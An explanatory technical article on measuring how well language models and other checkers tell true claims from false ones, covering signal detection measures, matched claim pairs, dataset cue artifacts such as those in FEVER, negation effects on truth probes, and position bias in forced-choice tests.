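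Scores with many ties give a cruder ROC curve. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), as cited by Cacioli (2026) in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found that when models state their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 78% of their answers fall on three round numbers. The probabilities that a model assigns to its answer words are finer-grained, but some companies do not release them. With only "true" and "false" verdicts, the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under the straight lines joining these points is (1 + H − FA)/2, which is balanced accuracy. On their verdicts alone, A and B therefore both have an AUROC of 0.65.

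AUROC also predicts how often a judge will correctly pick the false claim when shown one true and one false claim, because it is the probability that the false claim gets the higher doubt score. This prediction doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed. It does assume that the order of the claims doesn't affect the judge's choice and that each claim gets the same score it would get alone, though showing claims side by side can change their scores.

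### What A's lead over B depends on

Under the equal-variance model, d′ determines the whole ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve back into a share. The AUROC is 0.77 for A and 0.71 for B, so in forced choice A should be right about 77% of the time and B about 71%.

These figures depend on the shape of the hills, which can't be determined from a single pair of rates. For example, each checker might know the answer for 30% of the claims and guess on the rest. If A guessed "false" 86% of the time and B 50%, that would reproduce their rates exactly. They would then know the same amount, and their ROC curves would be identical, with a straight slope. Alternatively, the hills might be normal, with the one for false claims half as wide as the one for true claims. That would also fit both checkers' rates exactly,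 but B would be better at telling true claims from false ones.

| Assumption | A's AUROC | B's AUROC | A's detection rate if its false-alarm rate were 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curves of equal width | 0.77 | 0.71 | 70% |
| Knows some answers, guesses the rest | 0.76 | 0.76 | 60% |
| Normal curves, false-claim hill half as wide | 0.64 | 0.70 | 39% |

The last column shows how to decide between the three assumptions. A tester who got A to raise its threshold, or who collected its doubt scores, would have a second point on its curve, and the assumptions predict very different positions for that point. Experiments on human perception usually produce bowed curves, as the normal model predicts, rather than straight ones. Hills of unequal width can also produce a bowed curve, so to compare the widths, a tester can plot z(H) against z(FA) at several thresholds. If the hills are normal, the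 points lie on a straight line whose slope is the width of the true-claim hill divided by the width of the false-claim hill. A slope of 1 means the widths are equal, and B would overtake A at a slope of about 1.4.

### Does the theory fit language models?

The theory centrally predicts that a change affecting only response bias will shift c but not d′. Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread* by asking six open models, before and after assistant training, whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts were AI-written and others that 80% were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14, with no consistent direction. In a third of the 72 comparisons, c could not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough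 under every prompt, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. The prediction held approximately, though for judgments of authorship rather than truth.

Laubrock also gave the models 748 matched pairs of true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. Here the doubt score came from the probabilities of "True" and "False", and Laubrock calculated d′ from AUROC. Before assistant training, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B both answered "False" almost every time, so both would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only false statements. But OLMo tended to give higher doubt scores to the false statements (d′ = 0.80), while Apertus tended to give higher doubt scores to the true ones (d′ = −0.88).

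Response bias raises or lowers doubt about all statements alike, so it cannot explain a d′ below zero. Apertus must have ranked the statements by something negatively correlated with their truth. This may have been whether the city and country belonged together, because the pattern in its internal activity that separated true from false in simple statements tracked that match regardless of the "not". After the first stage of assistant training, d′ was 3.36 for OLMo and 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could register.

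*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the theory to models answering questions rather than judging supplied claims. Three small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words), for a total of 168,000 trials. The confidence score was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer, and the ROC curve showed how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones.

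AUROC rose with temperature for all three models, and c changed as well. If temperature affected only response bias, AUROC would have stayed the same. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, AUROC rose from 0.75 at the lowest temperature to 0.86 at the highest, although the model had learned nothing new and its share of right answers fell from 59% to 34%. Cacioli attributes the rise to higher temperatures spreading out the confidence scores, so that right and wrong answers lie further apart. A higher temperature also changes the answers themselves, so each temperature has a different set of items to separate, whereas the items stay the same in a test with supplied claims.

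The study also found slopes below 1 in every condition, which would mean that confidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. Cacioli suggests that models have learned some right answers thoroughly and others barely, while their wrong answers cluster in between. At a temperature of 1, the slopes on the main question set were 0.63 for Llama's assistant version, 0.57 for Mistral 7B and 0.78 for the Llama base model.

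Cacioli's follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, revised much of this. The program that marked the answers had often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but 26% of another's. After the follow-up partly corrected the marking and grouped the scores differently, the slopes were 0.91, 0.78 and 1.18, and a fourth model, Gemma 2 9B, had a slope of 1.01. Unequal widths therefore seem real for some models, but not always in the same direction. The correction does not explain the change for the base model, whose slope in the follow-up was already 1.18 before it. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on the method.

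The ranking of the models changed too. The first study, using a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths, put Mistral well above Llama's assistant version, at 1.97 to 1.39. After correction, Mistral is below it, at 1.12 to 1.35. The follow-up also measured how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness the confidence score removes. As temperature increased from 0.3 to 1, this amount barely changed for three of the four models and rose clearly only for the Llama base model, so the first study's rise in AUROC may not be general.

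The first study included a forced-choice test, but it was too easy to check the theory's prediction. The two assistant models chose the correct answer out of four 97.5% and 94.5% of the time. The difficulty of such a test depends heavily on which wrong answers it uses. Cacioli found that the probabilities models gave to correct answers and to randomly drawn wrong answers were separated by 1.7 to 3.4 standard deviations. In most conditions, however, the probabilities they gave to correct answers and to their own mistakes were hardly distinguishable, because the mistakes were fluent.

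FlipAct, by Dong and colleagues, shows what c adds to a score, although it concerns actions rather than claims. On When2Call, which tests when models choose to use a software tool, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy but made opposite mistakes. Their values of c were +0.76 and −0.64 respectively, where a positive value means reluctance to act. Dong and colleagues then shifted c in four other models by training each to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity they had nudged towards acting. AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its old value on the five tests where they could measure it. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant, and fell by about ten in one case where the model already acted whenever it should. They warn that c has no common zero across tests, because it depends on each test's mix of examples.

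### What each measure leaves out

Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0.30 for both A and B. On the ROC plot, it is the height of a checker's point above the diagonal. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks checkers in the same order as J.

J is the right measure for someone who will use a checker's verdicts without adjustment to compare how often sources are wrong. Suppose 10% of one website's claims are false and 30% of another's. A would label 63% of the first website's claims false and 69% of the second's, while B would label 38% and 44% false. Both checkers shrink the true gap of 20 points to 6, which is 20 times J. *Balanced Accuracy* uses this argument to recommend J for choosing AI judges. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge chosen by balanced accuracy was the best at ranking the models under test 75% of the time, compared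 with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1.

The paper's examples show that J and d′ can disagree. One judge caught 50 of 200 violations and raised 20 false alarms in 800 other cases. A second caught 40 violations and raised no false alarms. J is 0.225 for the first judge and 0.20 for the second, while d′, with the log-linear correction, is 1.28 for the first and 2.39 for the second. The first judge is slightly better if the verdicts are used as they stand. The second might be much better if its threshold can be changed, but that conclusion depends on the equal-variance model and on the second judge having raised no false alarms. A single false alarm would cut its d′ to 2.06.

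The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between labels and verdicts when each is coded as 0 or 1. With TP for false claims labelled false, TN for true claims labelled true, FP for true claims labelled false and FN for false claims labelled true, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

MCC uses all four cells, and unlike F1 it stays the same if "true" becomes the positive verdict. It is (90 × 40 − 60 × 10)/√(150 × 100 × 100 × 50) = 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B, but A's higher value does not show better discrimination. When half the claims are false, MCC is J divided by 2√(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of claims labelled false, so if two checkers have the same J, the one that favours one verdict more strongly gets a higher MCC. MCC also depends on the mix of claims, and with 100 false and 900 true claims, A and B would both get 0.19. For a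 program that always gives the same verdict, MCC is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

| Measure | A | B | Changes with the mix of claims? | Changes with the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% | No | Yes |
| Youden's J | 0.30 | 0.30 | No | Yes |
| MCC | 0.35 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.77 | No | Not if the hills are normal and equally wide |
| AUROC (inferred from d′) | 0.77 | 0.71 | No | No |
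| c | −0.77 | 0 | No | Yes, by design |

AUROC is the safest measure of discrimination when scores are available, because it requires no assumptions about the shape of the score distributions. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and a high value does not guarantee good verdicts. OLMo's answers to the negated statements had an AUROC of about 0.71 even though nearly every verdict was "False". Reporting AUROC together with the detection and false-alarm rates shows how well a model's scores separate true claims from false ones and how accurate its verdicts are.

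These measures don't assess calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated model rates claims as 80% likely to be false, 80% of them are false. Halving all of that model's doubt scores would make it poorly calibrated but wouldn't change its AUROC, because the claims would keep the same ranking. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, while a score that doesn't discriminate gives them no information.

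Cacioli illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. The first reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. The second reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. It is right 80% of the time and its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident, but discarding its 60% answers leaves only right ones.

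## Building matched pairs of true and false claims

AUROC and d′ measure how well a checker separates false claims from true ones, but not what it uses to separate them. Suppose a tester takes true claims from an encyclopedia and false ones from a rumour website. The two sources differ in topic, length and tone, so a program that only counted exclamation marks might do well. Matched pairs remove these differences by giving each true claim a false counterpart that is identical except for the detail that decides its truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives the example of "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". These claims differ only in the last word, so a checker has to use that word to tell them apart.

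### Clues in the wording of FEVER

Researchers learned how much such differences matter from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset released in 2018. Crowd workers wrote its claims from Wikipedia and made many of the false ones by altering true statements. A checker has to decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports the claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information to do either.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether fact-checking models needed the evidence by training BERT, an early language model, on the claims alone. It chose the right verdict 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same verdict. That was only about 8 points below NSMN, a leading system that used the evidence.

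Much of the explanation is that crowd workers often used the same few phrases to turn true statements into false ones. In the training data, the evidence refuted 83% of the claims containing "did not", 88% of those with "failed to" and 90% of those with "yet to". These phrases were at least as strongly associated with refuted claims in the data Schuster and colleagues used for testing, so a model that had learned them could do well there too.

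BERT might also have learned some of the answers from Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. To separate the effects of knowledge and wording, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, once starting with word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) learned from a large body of text, and once with random vectors. Learned vectors carry some knowledge of the world, while random ones carry none. The classifier scored 57.3% with learned vectors and 54.1% with random ones, so most of the advantage over 33.3% did not require outside knowledge.

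The clues were even more useful when the only verdicts were "supported" and "refuted". *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 79.1% of these claims right without evidence and 92.2% with it.

### The symmetric test set and contrast sets

Schuster and colleagues responded by building a test in which the claim alone is useless. They took a FEVER claim and its evidence, and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that contradict the originals. They then combined each claim with each piece of evidence:

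| | Evidence calls Tim Roth an English actor | Evidence calls Tim Roth an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| **"Tim Roth is an English actor."** | Supported | Refuted |
| **"Tim Roth is an American actor."** | Refuted | Supported |

Schuster and colleagues turned 239 FEVER items into 956 combinations of claim and evidence, which they called the symmetric test set. Every claim appears once with each verdict, so a classifier that ignores the evidence gets exactly half of the items right. A model that answers from memory also gets half right, because it will call Roth English regardless of the evidence.

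Three systems scored between 80.8% and 86.2% on ordinary FEVER items but between 55.9% and 58.7% on the new ones. Labeling errors can explain little of this drop, since two people who checked 285 of the items agreed with the labels 94% of the time. Schuster and colleagues attribute the drop to phrases the systems had learned to rely on, though the altered evidence may also have been harder because it contradicts real facts.

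It was difficult to weaken that reliance through training. When Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training examples that broke the usual link between phrase and verdict, BERT's score on the symmetric set rose from 58.3% to 61.6%. The best result listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) was 66.3%, from a different method. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) advises developers of practical fact-checking systems not to test them on FEVER alone. It also describes a successor, VitaminC, which keeps the claim fixed and pairs it with two almost identically worded passages, one that supports the claim and one that contradicts it.

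*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method. A contrast set starts with an item from an existing test and adds slightly edited versions, most of which have a different right answer. One item is a true description of two chow dogs standing face to face in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes it false. A contrast set is almost the reverse of an adversarial example, which alters an item to change the model's answer while the right answer stays the same.

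Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. One person could write roughly 1,000 good items in about a week. They recommend that the original test's designers write the edits, because the designers know best which abilities the test should measure. They also note that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but cannot prove that it has one, since nobody can write every possible variation of an item.

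### From a true claim to a matched pair

The first step is to choose a true claim and record its source, its date and any definition it depends on. Definitions matter even for a pair as simple as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Ancient astronomers counted the Sun among the planets, so the second claim is false only under the modern definition.

Next, the writer changes one detail. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) gives useful rules for this, though it applies them to descriptions of images. The rules allow only one change per description and forbid synonyms, since replacing "couch" with "sofa" leaves a description true. The replacement should be about as specific as the original. The rules also forbid swapping the two things in a symmetric relation, because if a dog is near a horse, the horse is near the dog.

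Several edits of "The Sun is a star" show what can go wrong:

| Edited claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| The Sun is a planet. | None, under the modern definition |
| The Sun is a yellow dwarf. | Still true, because a yellow dwarf is a kind of star |
| Sirius is a star. | Still true, because Sirius is a star too |
| The Sun is a bicycle. | So absurd that rejecting it takes no astronomy |
| The Sun is not a star. | "Not" gives it away if only the false claims contain that word |
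| The Sun is secretly just a planet. | The extra words change its length and tone |

A replacement should be the same type of thing as the original, which rules out the bicycle, and about as familiar. If the false claims named obscure towns and the true ones famous cities, a model could score well by labeling any claim with a famous name as true. Word-frequency lists help to find replacements of similar familiarity and to remove items that are probably absent from a model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, dropped a pairing of a medicine and a disease if either name was missing from every text collection in such a list.

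Matching within each pair is not enough if the same replacement keeps returning. If "planet" appears in 50 false claims and no true ones, a model can learn, or a tester may wrongly conclude that it knows, that claims with "planet" in them are false. The remedy is to use each word on both sides:

| | "... is a star" | "... is a planet" |
|---|---|---|
| **The Sun** | True | False |
| **Jupiter** | False | True |

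The two true claims together contain the same words as the two false ones. A program that scores a claim by adding up points for each word would therefore have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these four claims, whatever points each word is given. To do better, a program must use information about which subject goes with which category.

The writer then has to check the edited claim, because changing a true statement does not guarantee a false one. "Paris is in the United States," for example, is true of Paris, Texas. To avoid such errors, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad recorded every country that has a city of the same name. When they paired a medicine with a disease it does not treat, they also made sure that the disease's name shared no words with the names of diseases it does treat.

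The last step is to check for leftover clues with a classifier that has no factual knowledge, such as one given only a claim's length and its words, represented by random vectors. Its AUROC on new pairs should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, the words the classifier relies on most will usually reveal the problem. A strong language model is unsuitable for this check because it may do well by recalling the facts, which is what a test of memory is supposed to measure.

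Both claims in a pair have to go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a classifier that has learned that "The Sun is a star" is true may call "The Sun is a planet" true as well, because most of the words are the same. Such mistakes lower its score and could hide a real clue. Vicidomini keeps related claims together, as do Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad.

Punctuation can affect the results when researchers study a model's internal activity. Vicidomini recorded this activity at the last token of each sentence. When the sentences ended with a full stop, both members of a pair had the same last token, so they could not be told apart before the model had done any processing (an AUROC of 0.500). Without the full stop, the last token was part of the answer word, and the average AUROC at that stage was 0.534 across six models. Although this clue was small, leaving out the full stop made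 truth appear always to lie along a single dimension of the model's activity, which was not the case when the full stop was included.

### Swaps, negations and invented things

A tester can make a false counterpart in several ways, and they do not all measure the same ability.

| Counterpart | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity or category | The Sun is a planet. | The new claim may be true, or the replacement may be much more or less familiar |
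| Swapped number | The Sun is about 2.6 billion years old. | The size of the change largely decides how hard the item is |
| Negation | The Sun is not a star. | The model needs to handle "not" as well as know the fact |
| Invented thing | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | The model may have no grounds for either verdict |

With numerical claims, a tester can control the difficulty by choosing how much to change the number, as *GeoContext* did with distances. But a very small change may not make the claim false. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and many sources round this to 4.5 billion, so 4.5 billion would be a poor choice for the false claim.

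#### Why "not" is more than a small edit

Inserting "not" reliably turns a true statement into a false one, but it also adds a word that the other statement in the pair lacks. FEVER showed that such words can be strong clues to whether a claim is labeled true or false. Research on the internals of language models gives another reason for caution.

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the sentence is true. In effect, the probe finds a direction in the space of possible lists that separates true statements from false ones. Probes trained only on statements without "not" often fail on statements that contain it.

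Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate a model's internal state for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average state for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements and runs the opposite way for negated ones.

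The formula shows when a probe will go wrong. The difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will tend to look along t_G + t_P. Seen along that direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative, and the probe ranks negated statements backwards. Vicidomini found an almost complete reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative facts and 0.079 for negated ones.

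How well a probe handles negation depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10 of 32, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. The two were level at layer 12, and by the middle layers t_G dominated and the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues think the two directions they found reflect a stage in the processing rather than truth in general. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success across negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe, although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as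 a success.

A model can answer correctly where a probe fails, but some models' answers go wrong in the same way. In Laubrock's tests, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus did badly on negated statements about cities but judged simple affirmative ones almost perfectly, with a d′ of at least 4.38. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B judged the negated ones well. A test built from negations would have ranked OLMo 2 and Apertus far below the other two because of how they handled "not", even though they had clearly learned where the cities were.

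After assistant training, all six models that Laubrock studied had a d′ of at least 3.10 on the negated statements, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.99, so short negations are a much smaller problem for models with this training. The improvement may be partly due to practice. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false in OLMo 2's assistant-training data and estimated about 2,300 in Apertus's. Many of these requests involved negation, but this doesn't prove that the practice caused the improvement.

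Testers who want to include negation can use it equally often in true and false claims. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a planet" are true, while "The Sun is a planet" and "The Sun is not a star" are false, so "not" doesn't predict whether a claim is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about cities come close to this balance, with 1,392 true and 1,358 false affirmative statements and 1,376 true and 1,374 false negated ones. Testers can then report results for affirmative and negated claims separately, which shows whether a model's errors come from the facts or from the negation.

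#### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Claims about invented things raise a different problem because a model has learned nothing about them in training. It can reject "The Sun is a planet" if it has learned that the Sun is a star, but it has no comparable basis for rejecting "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that such a statement is neither true nor false for the model. They define a statement as true for a model if what it learned in training sufficiently supports the statement, false if it sufficiently supports the opposite, and neither if it sufficiently supports neither one. The sentence about Staakess is still neither true nor false for the model when "not" is added.

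One study tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. When asked directly, with "neither" as an option, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, called too many statements false. Probes trained only on true and false statements did no better at recognising a third group, statements about invented things. They often confidently classified these as true or false, even though they could return no clear verdict. Probes trained on all three groups did much better, which suggests that the models represent unfamiliar statements differently from false ones.

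A model may therefore label a claim about an invented city false because it has information that contradicts the claim or because it has no information about the city. A test with only two possible answers cannot distinguish these cases. A better test allows a third answer and compares the invented city with a real but little-known one instead of Paris. The invented names must also resemble real ones, so that unusual spelling does not reveal which are invented. For this reason, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated their invented names with a program that learned from real names which letters tend to follow one another.

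They then checked that the names really were invented. Of 500 generated city names, they removed 190 that were in a geographical database and another 91 because a web search found a real city whose name differed by only a letter or two, which left 219. Of 500 invented medicine names, 243 passed similar checks. Without this step, the test could have penalised models for recognising real places.

### False claims that turn out to be true

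Automatic editing makes it much more common for a claim meant to be false to turn out true. For example, a program that swaps one science for another might change "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" to "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", which is also true. Gardner and colleagues doubt that simple rules can solve this, since a program that reliably changes the right answer must usually already be able to do the task.

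Kargi and colleagues measured how often edits meant to make a caption false left it true, using the data they used to train an image-captioning checker. A language model had edited parts of the captions without seeing the images. A second model, which could see the images, checked 1,000 of these edits and flagged 24.6% as accidentally true. The share was 26.4% for edits to an object or its properties and 22.8% for edits to the relation between two objects.

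These figures are rough because the second model also made mistakes. On a separate set of 816 decisions, it agreed with people 80.3% of the time about objects but only 55.8% of the time about relations, little better than chance. Kargi and colleagues accepted some noise in the training data, but for the test they inspected every edit by hand and discarded any that were true or ambiguous, which left 1,437 comparisons. In ReFACT, a test of scientific answers, only 57 to 58% of the generated falsehoods passed human checks.

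The effect of accidental truth on a score is easy to work out. Let e be the share of supposedly false claims that are really true, d the checker's detection rate on claims that really are false, and f its false-alarm rate. If the checker treats the mislabelled claims like any other true ones, its measured detection rate is

(1 − e)d + ef.

Subtracting f gives the measured value of Youden's J, which is (1 − e)(d − f). With e at 24.6%, J would fall from 0.30 to 0.23 for both A and B. Because of the accidental truths, a perfect checker would appear to detect only 75.4% of the false claims, while a program that called everything false would still appear to detect 100%.

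### Pairs chosen because a model gets them right

Some researchers keep only the pairs that a model already judges correctly. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* to find which parts of a model produce its verdicts of "true" and "false". They kept 478 prompts for Qwen2.5 7B, 583 for Gemma 2 9B and 598 for Mistral 7B. This suits their purpose because they could hardly show that a part of the model supports a correct verdict on a pair the model gets wrong.

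The same selection would invalidate a test of how much a model knows. If a tester keeps only the pairs on which checker A judged both claims correctly, A scores 100%. B scores about 65% if its mistakes are unrelated to A's, even though the two had the same balanced accuracy on the full set. Removing the pairs that A gets right would be just as unfair to A. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without looking at any model's answers.

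Pairs can also be selected in less obvious ways. Vicidomini tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on 45 pairs of common facts that it could reproduce when asked to complete a sentence, and on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a larger and more obscure collection. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of 200 CounterFact prompts. A single direction in its internal activity separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.938 on the common facts and 0.792 on CounterFact. The collections differ in other ways too, but the first figure alone would give too favourable an impression. Schuster and colleagues also selected their 239 starting items from those that NSMN had judged correctly, so that any new errors had to come from the sentences they wrote. As they acknowledge, these items are therefore not a random sample of FEVER.

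### Pairs that were in the training data

Contamination occurs when test material appears in a model's training data. In the most serious case, the data include the test with its answers, and the model can reproduce them from memory. Contamination can also affect a new test, though less obviously. If the true claim in a pair is a sentence copied from Wikipedia, that exact sentence was probably in the training data, while the false claim, which the tester has just written, was not. The model could then favor the true claim because its wording is familiar.

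Testers cannot avoid this entirely, since a model only knows facts that it has come across in some form. But they can reword the true claim so that neither sentence in the pair appears anywhere else. Because models may have been trained on some of the existing tests, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used databases and fixed templates to make new statements, such as "The city of Riga is located in Latvia". True and false statements built this way are equally artificial. Once a test is public, though, its statements can end up in the training data of later models, and testers then need new pairs.

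When the task is to judge a claim against evidence, altering the evidence gives more protection against models answering from memory. Memorizing Tim Roth's nationality does not help a model on the symmetric test set, because half of the evidence there contradicts it.

### Are minimal edits too artificial?

Real misinformation is rarely a correct sentence with one word changed. It often has an emotional tone, an unreliable source and a misleading selection of facts, and a good fact-checker may reasonably treat these as warning signs. A test that removes them might underestimate how well a model would do on claims that people share. The test might also overestimate the model's performance, since "The Sun is a planet" is far simpler than most rumours.

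There is some evidence that natural claims contain clues to whether they are true. *Elastic weight consolidation* also tested RoBERTa on MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two collections of claims that people had made in public. On both, RoBERTa did better with the claim alone than with the claim and an accompanying text. But the accompanying text in these collections is not proper evidence, so this does not show that style is a better guide than facts. The paper considers such clues less of a problem in natural claims than in FEVER, where they came from how the dataset was made.

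Minimal edits isolate one cause. If a model rejects a sensational false rumour and accepts a dry true report, it may have responded to either the facts or the tone. Tone can't explain why a model accepts "The Sun is a star" and rejects "The Sun is a planet", since both are worded the same way. Tone is also an unreliable guide because anyone can write a false claim in a sober style, very easily with a language model. Natural claims are still needed to find out how a checker will do in practice, and Schuster and colleagues proposed their set as an addition to the ordinary FEVER test.

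Researchers can also make the edits more realistic without losing this control. Misleading texts often add a false detail to something true, and Kargi and colleagues imitate this with "half-truths". They start with a correct description of an image, such as "a dog", and add a plausible but wrong detail, such as a skateboard. CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a text fits an image, gave the correct short description the higher score in only 34.0% of cases on their main set.

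That result alone could mean that CLIP scores longer texts higher. Kargi and colleagues therefore added a third description, with a correct detail in place of the wrong one, and counted how often a model ranked the correct addition first, the short description second and the half-truth last. A general preference for long or short texts cannot produce that order. CLIP produced it in 18.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected from random ranking. A version of CLIP that Kargi and colleagues had trained on pairs of correct and altered details produced it in 58.2%.

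## Presenting claims singly, side by side or by probability

A tester can use a matched pair to test a model in three ways. The tester can ask the model to judge each claim separately, or show it both claims and ask it to choose the false one (a forced choice). The tester can also calculate a doubt score for each claim from the probabilities that the model assigns to words, without asking for a verdict. A model's results on the same claims can differ between these procedures.

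### Three procedures and what each controls

| Procedure | Sample prompt or formula | What it controls | Similar real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | "Is this claim true or false? The Sun is a planet." | The model cannot compare the claim with its counterpart | A reader asks about one headline |
| Forced choice | "One of these claims is false. Which one? A: The Sun is a star. B: The Sun is a planet." | A preference for "true" or "false" has no effect | An editor compares two versions of a sentence |
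| Probability scores | Doubt = P("false") / (P("true") + P("false")), calculated for each claim alone | Neither the threshold nor the order of the claims matters | A newsroom ranks thousands of claims for checking |

Response bias shows up only when a model judges each claim separately, because it can then label both claims in a pair true or both false. Each claim needs its own conversation, since a model that has just labeled "The Sun is a star" true may label "The Sun is a planet" false only because that is consistent with its previous answer.

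A forced choice reveals to the model that exactly one claim is false and which detail is in dispute. A reader checking a headline has neither piece of information.

### Position bias

Checker A labels 75% of claims false when it judges them singly. In a forced choice it has to reject exactly one claim in each pair, so this tendency can't affect its score. But it now answers "A" or "B", and it may have a position bias, which means favouring whichever claim comes first or whichever comes second.

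Signal detection theory can describe the effect. Let r₁ be a checker's accuracy when the right answer comes first and r₂ its accuracy when the right answer comes second. If the hills are normal and equally wide,

r₁ = Φ(m + b) and r₂ = Φ(m − b), with m = d′/√2,

where b is the strength of the preference for the first position. Checker B has a d′ of 0.77, which gives these results:

| Preference for first position (b) | Right answer first | Right answer second | Average | Right in both orders |
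|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 94% | 32% | 63% | 32% |
| 2 | 99% | 7% | 53% | 7% |

Putting the right answer first in half the pairs stops a checker from gaining by its position bias, but the bias still lowers its average. B's average falls from 71% to 53%, even though its ability to tell true claims from false ones is unchanged. A tester can correct for the bias by averaging z(r₁) and z(r₂) to get m, then taking Φ(m). For B, this gives 71% in every row.

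A stricter remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and give credit only if the model picks the true claim both times. Random guessing would then score ½ × ½ = 25% on average, and always picking the first claim would score 0%. However, always picking the longer claim would score 50% if length had nothing to do with truth, because changing the order doesn't change the lengths. A score above 25% therefore doesn't prove that a model recognises false claims.

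The two-order score also depends on both discrimination and position bias, as the last column of the table shows, assuming that B's doubts about the two claims do not change with their order. It is best to report the score with the accuracy in each order.

### MedFabric

In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) used two-order scoring on 646 pairs of medical answers. Earlier medical tests had often paired truths written by people with falsehoods written by models, so a detector could tell them apart by writing style. To prevent this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each correct answer and then produce a false version with one small change. In one pair, the true version reports higher mortality in people "with" head injuries, and the false version says "without".

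Two judges, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, identified the false answer in both orders for 37.6% and 41.2% of the pairs, respectively. They chose the same answer in both orders for 51% to 54% of the pairs. Counting each order separately, they were right about 61% and 65% of the time. They chose the wrong answer in both orders for 10% to 16% of the pairs, so most of their failures came from changing their choice when the order changed.

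Other judges were much worse. One Phi model picked the first answer 97% of the time. Yi-1.5-9B chose the same answer in both orders for only 24% of the pairs and was right in both for 10.2%, well below random guessing.

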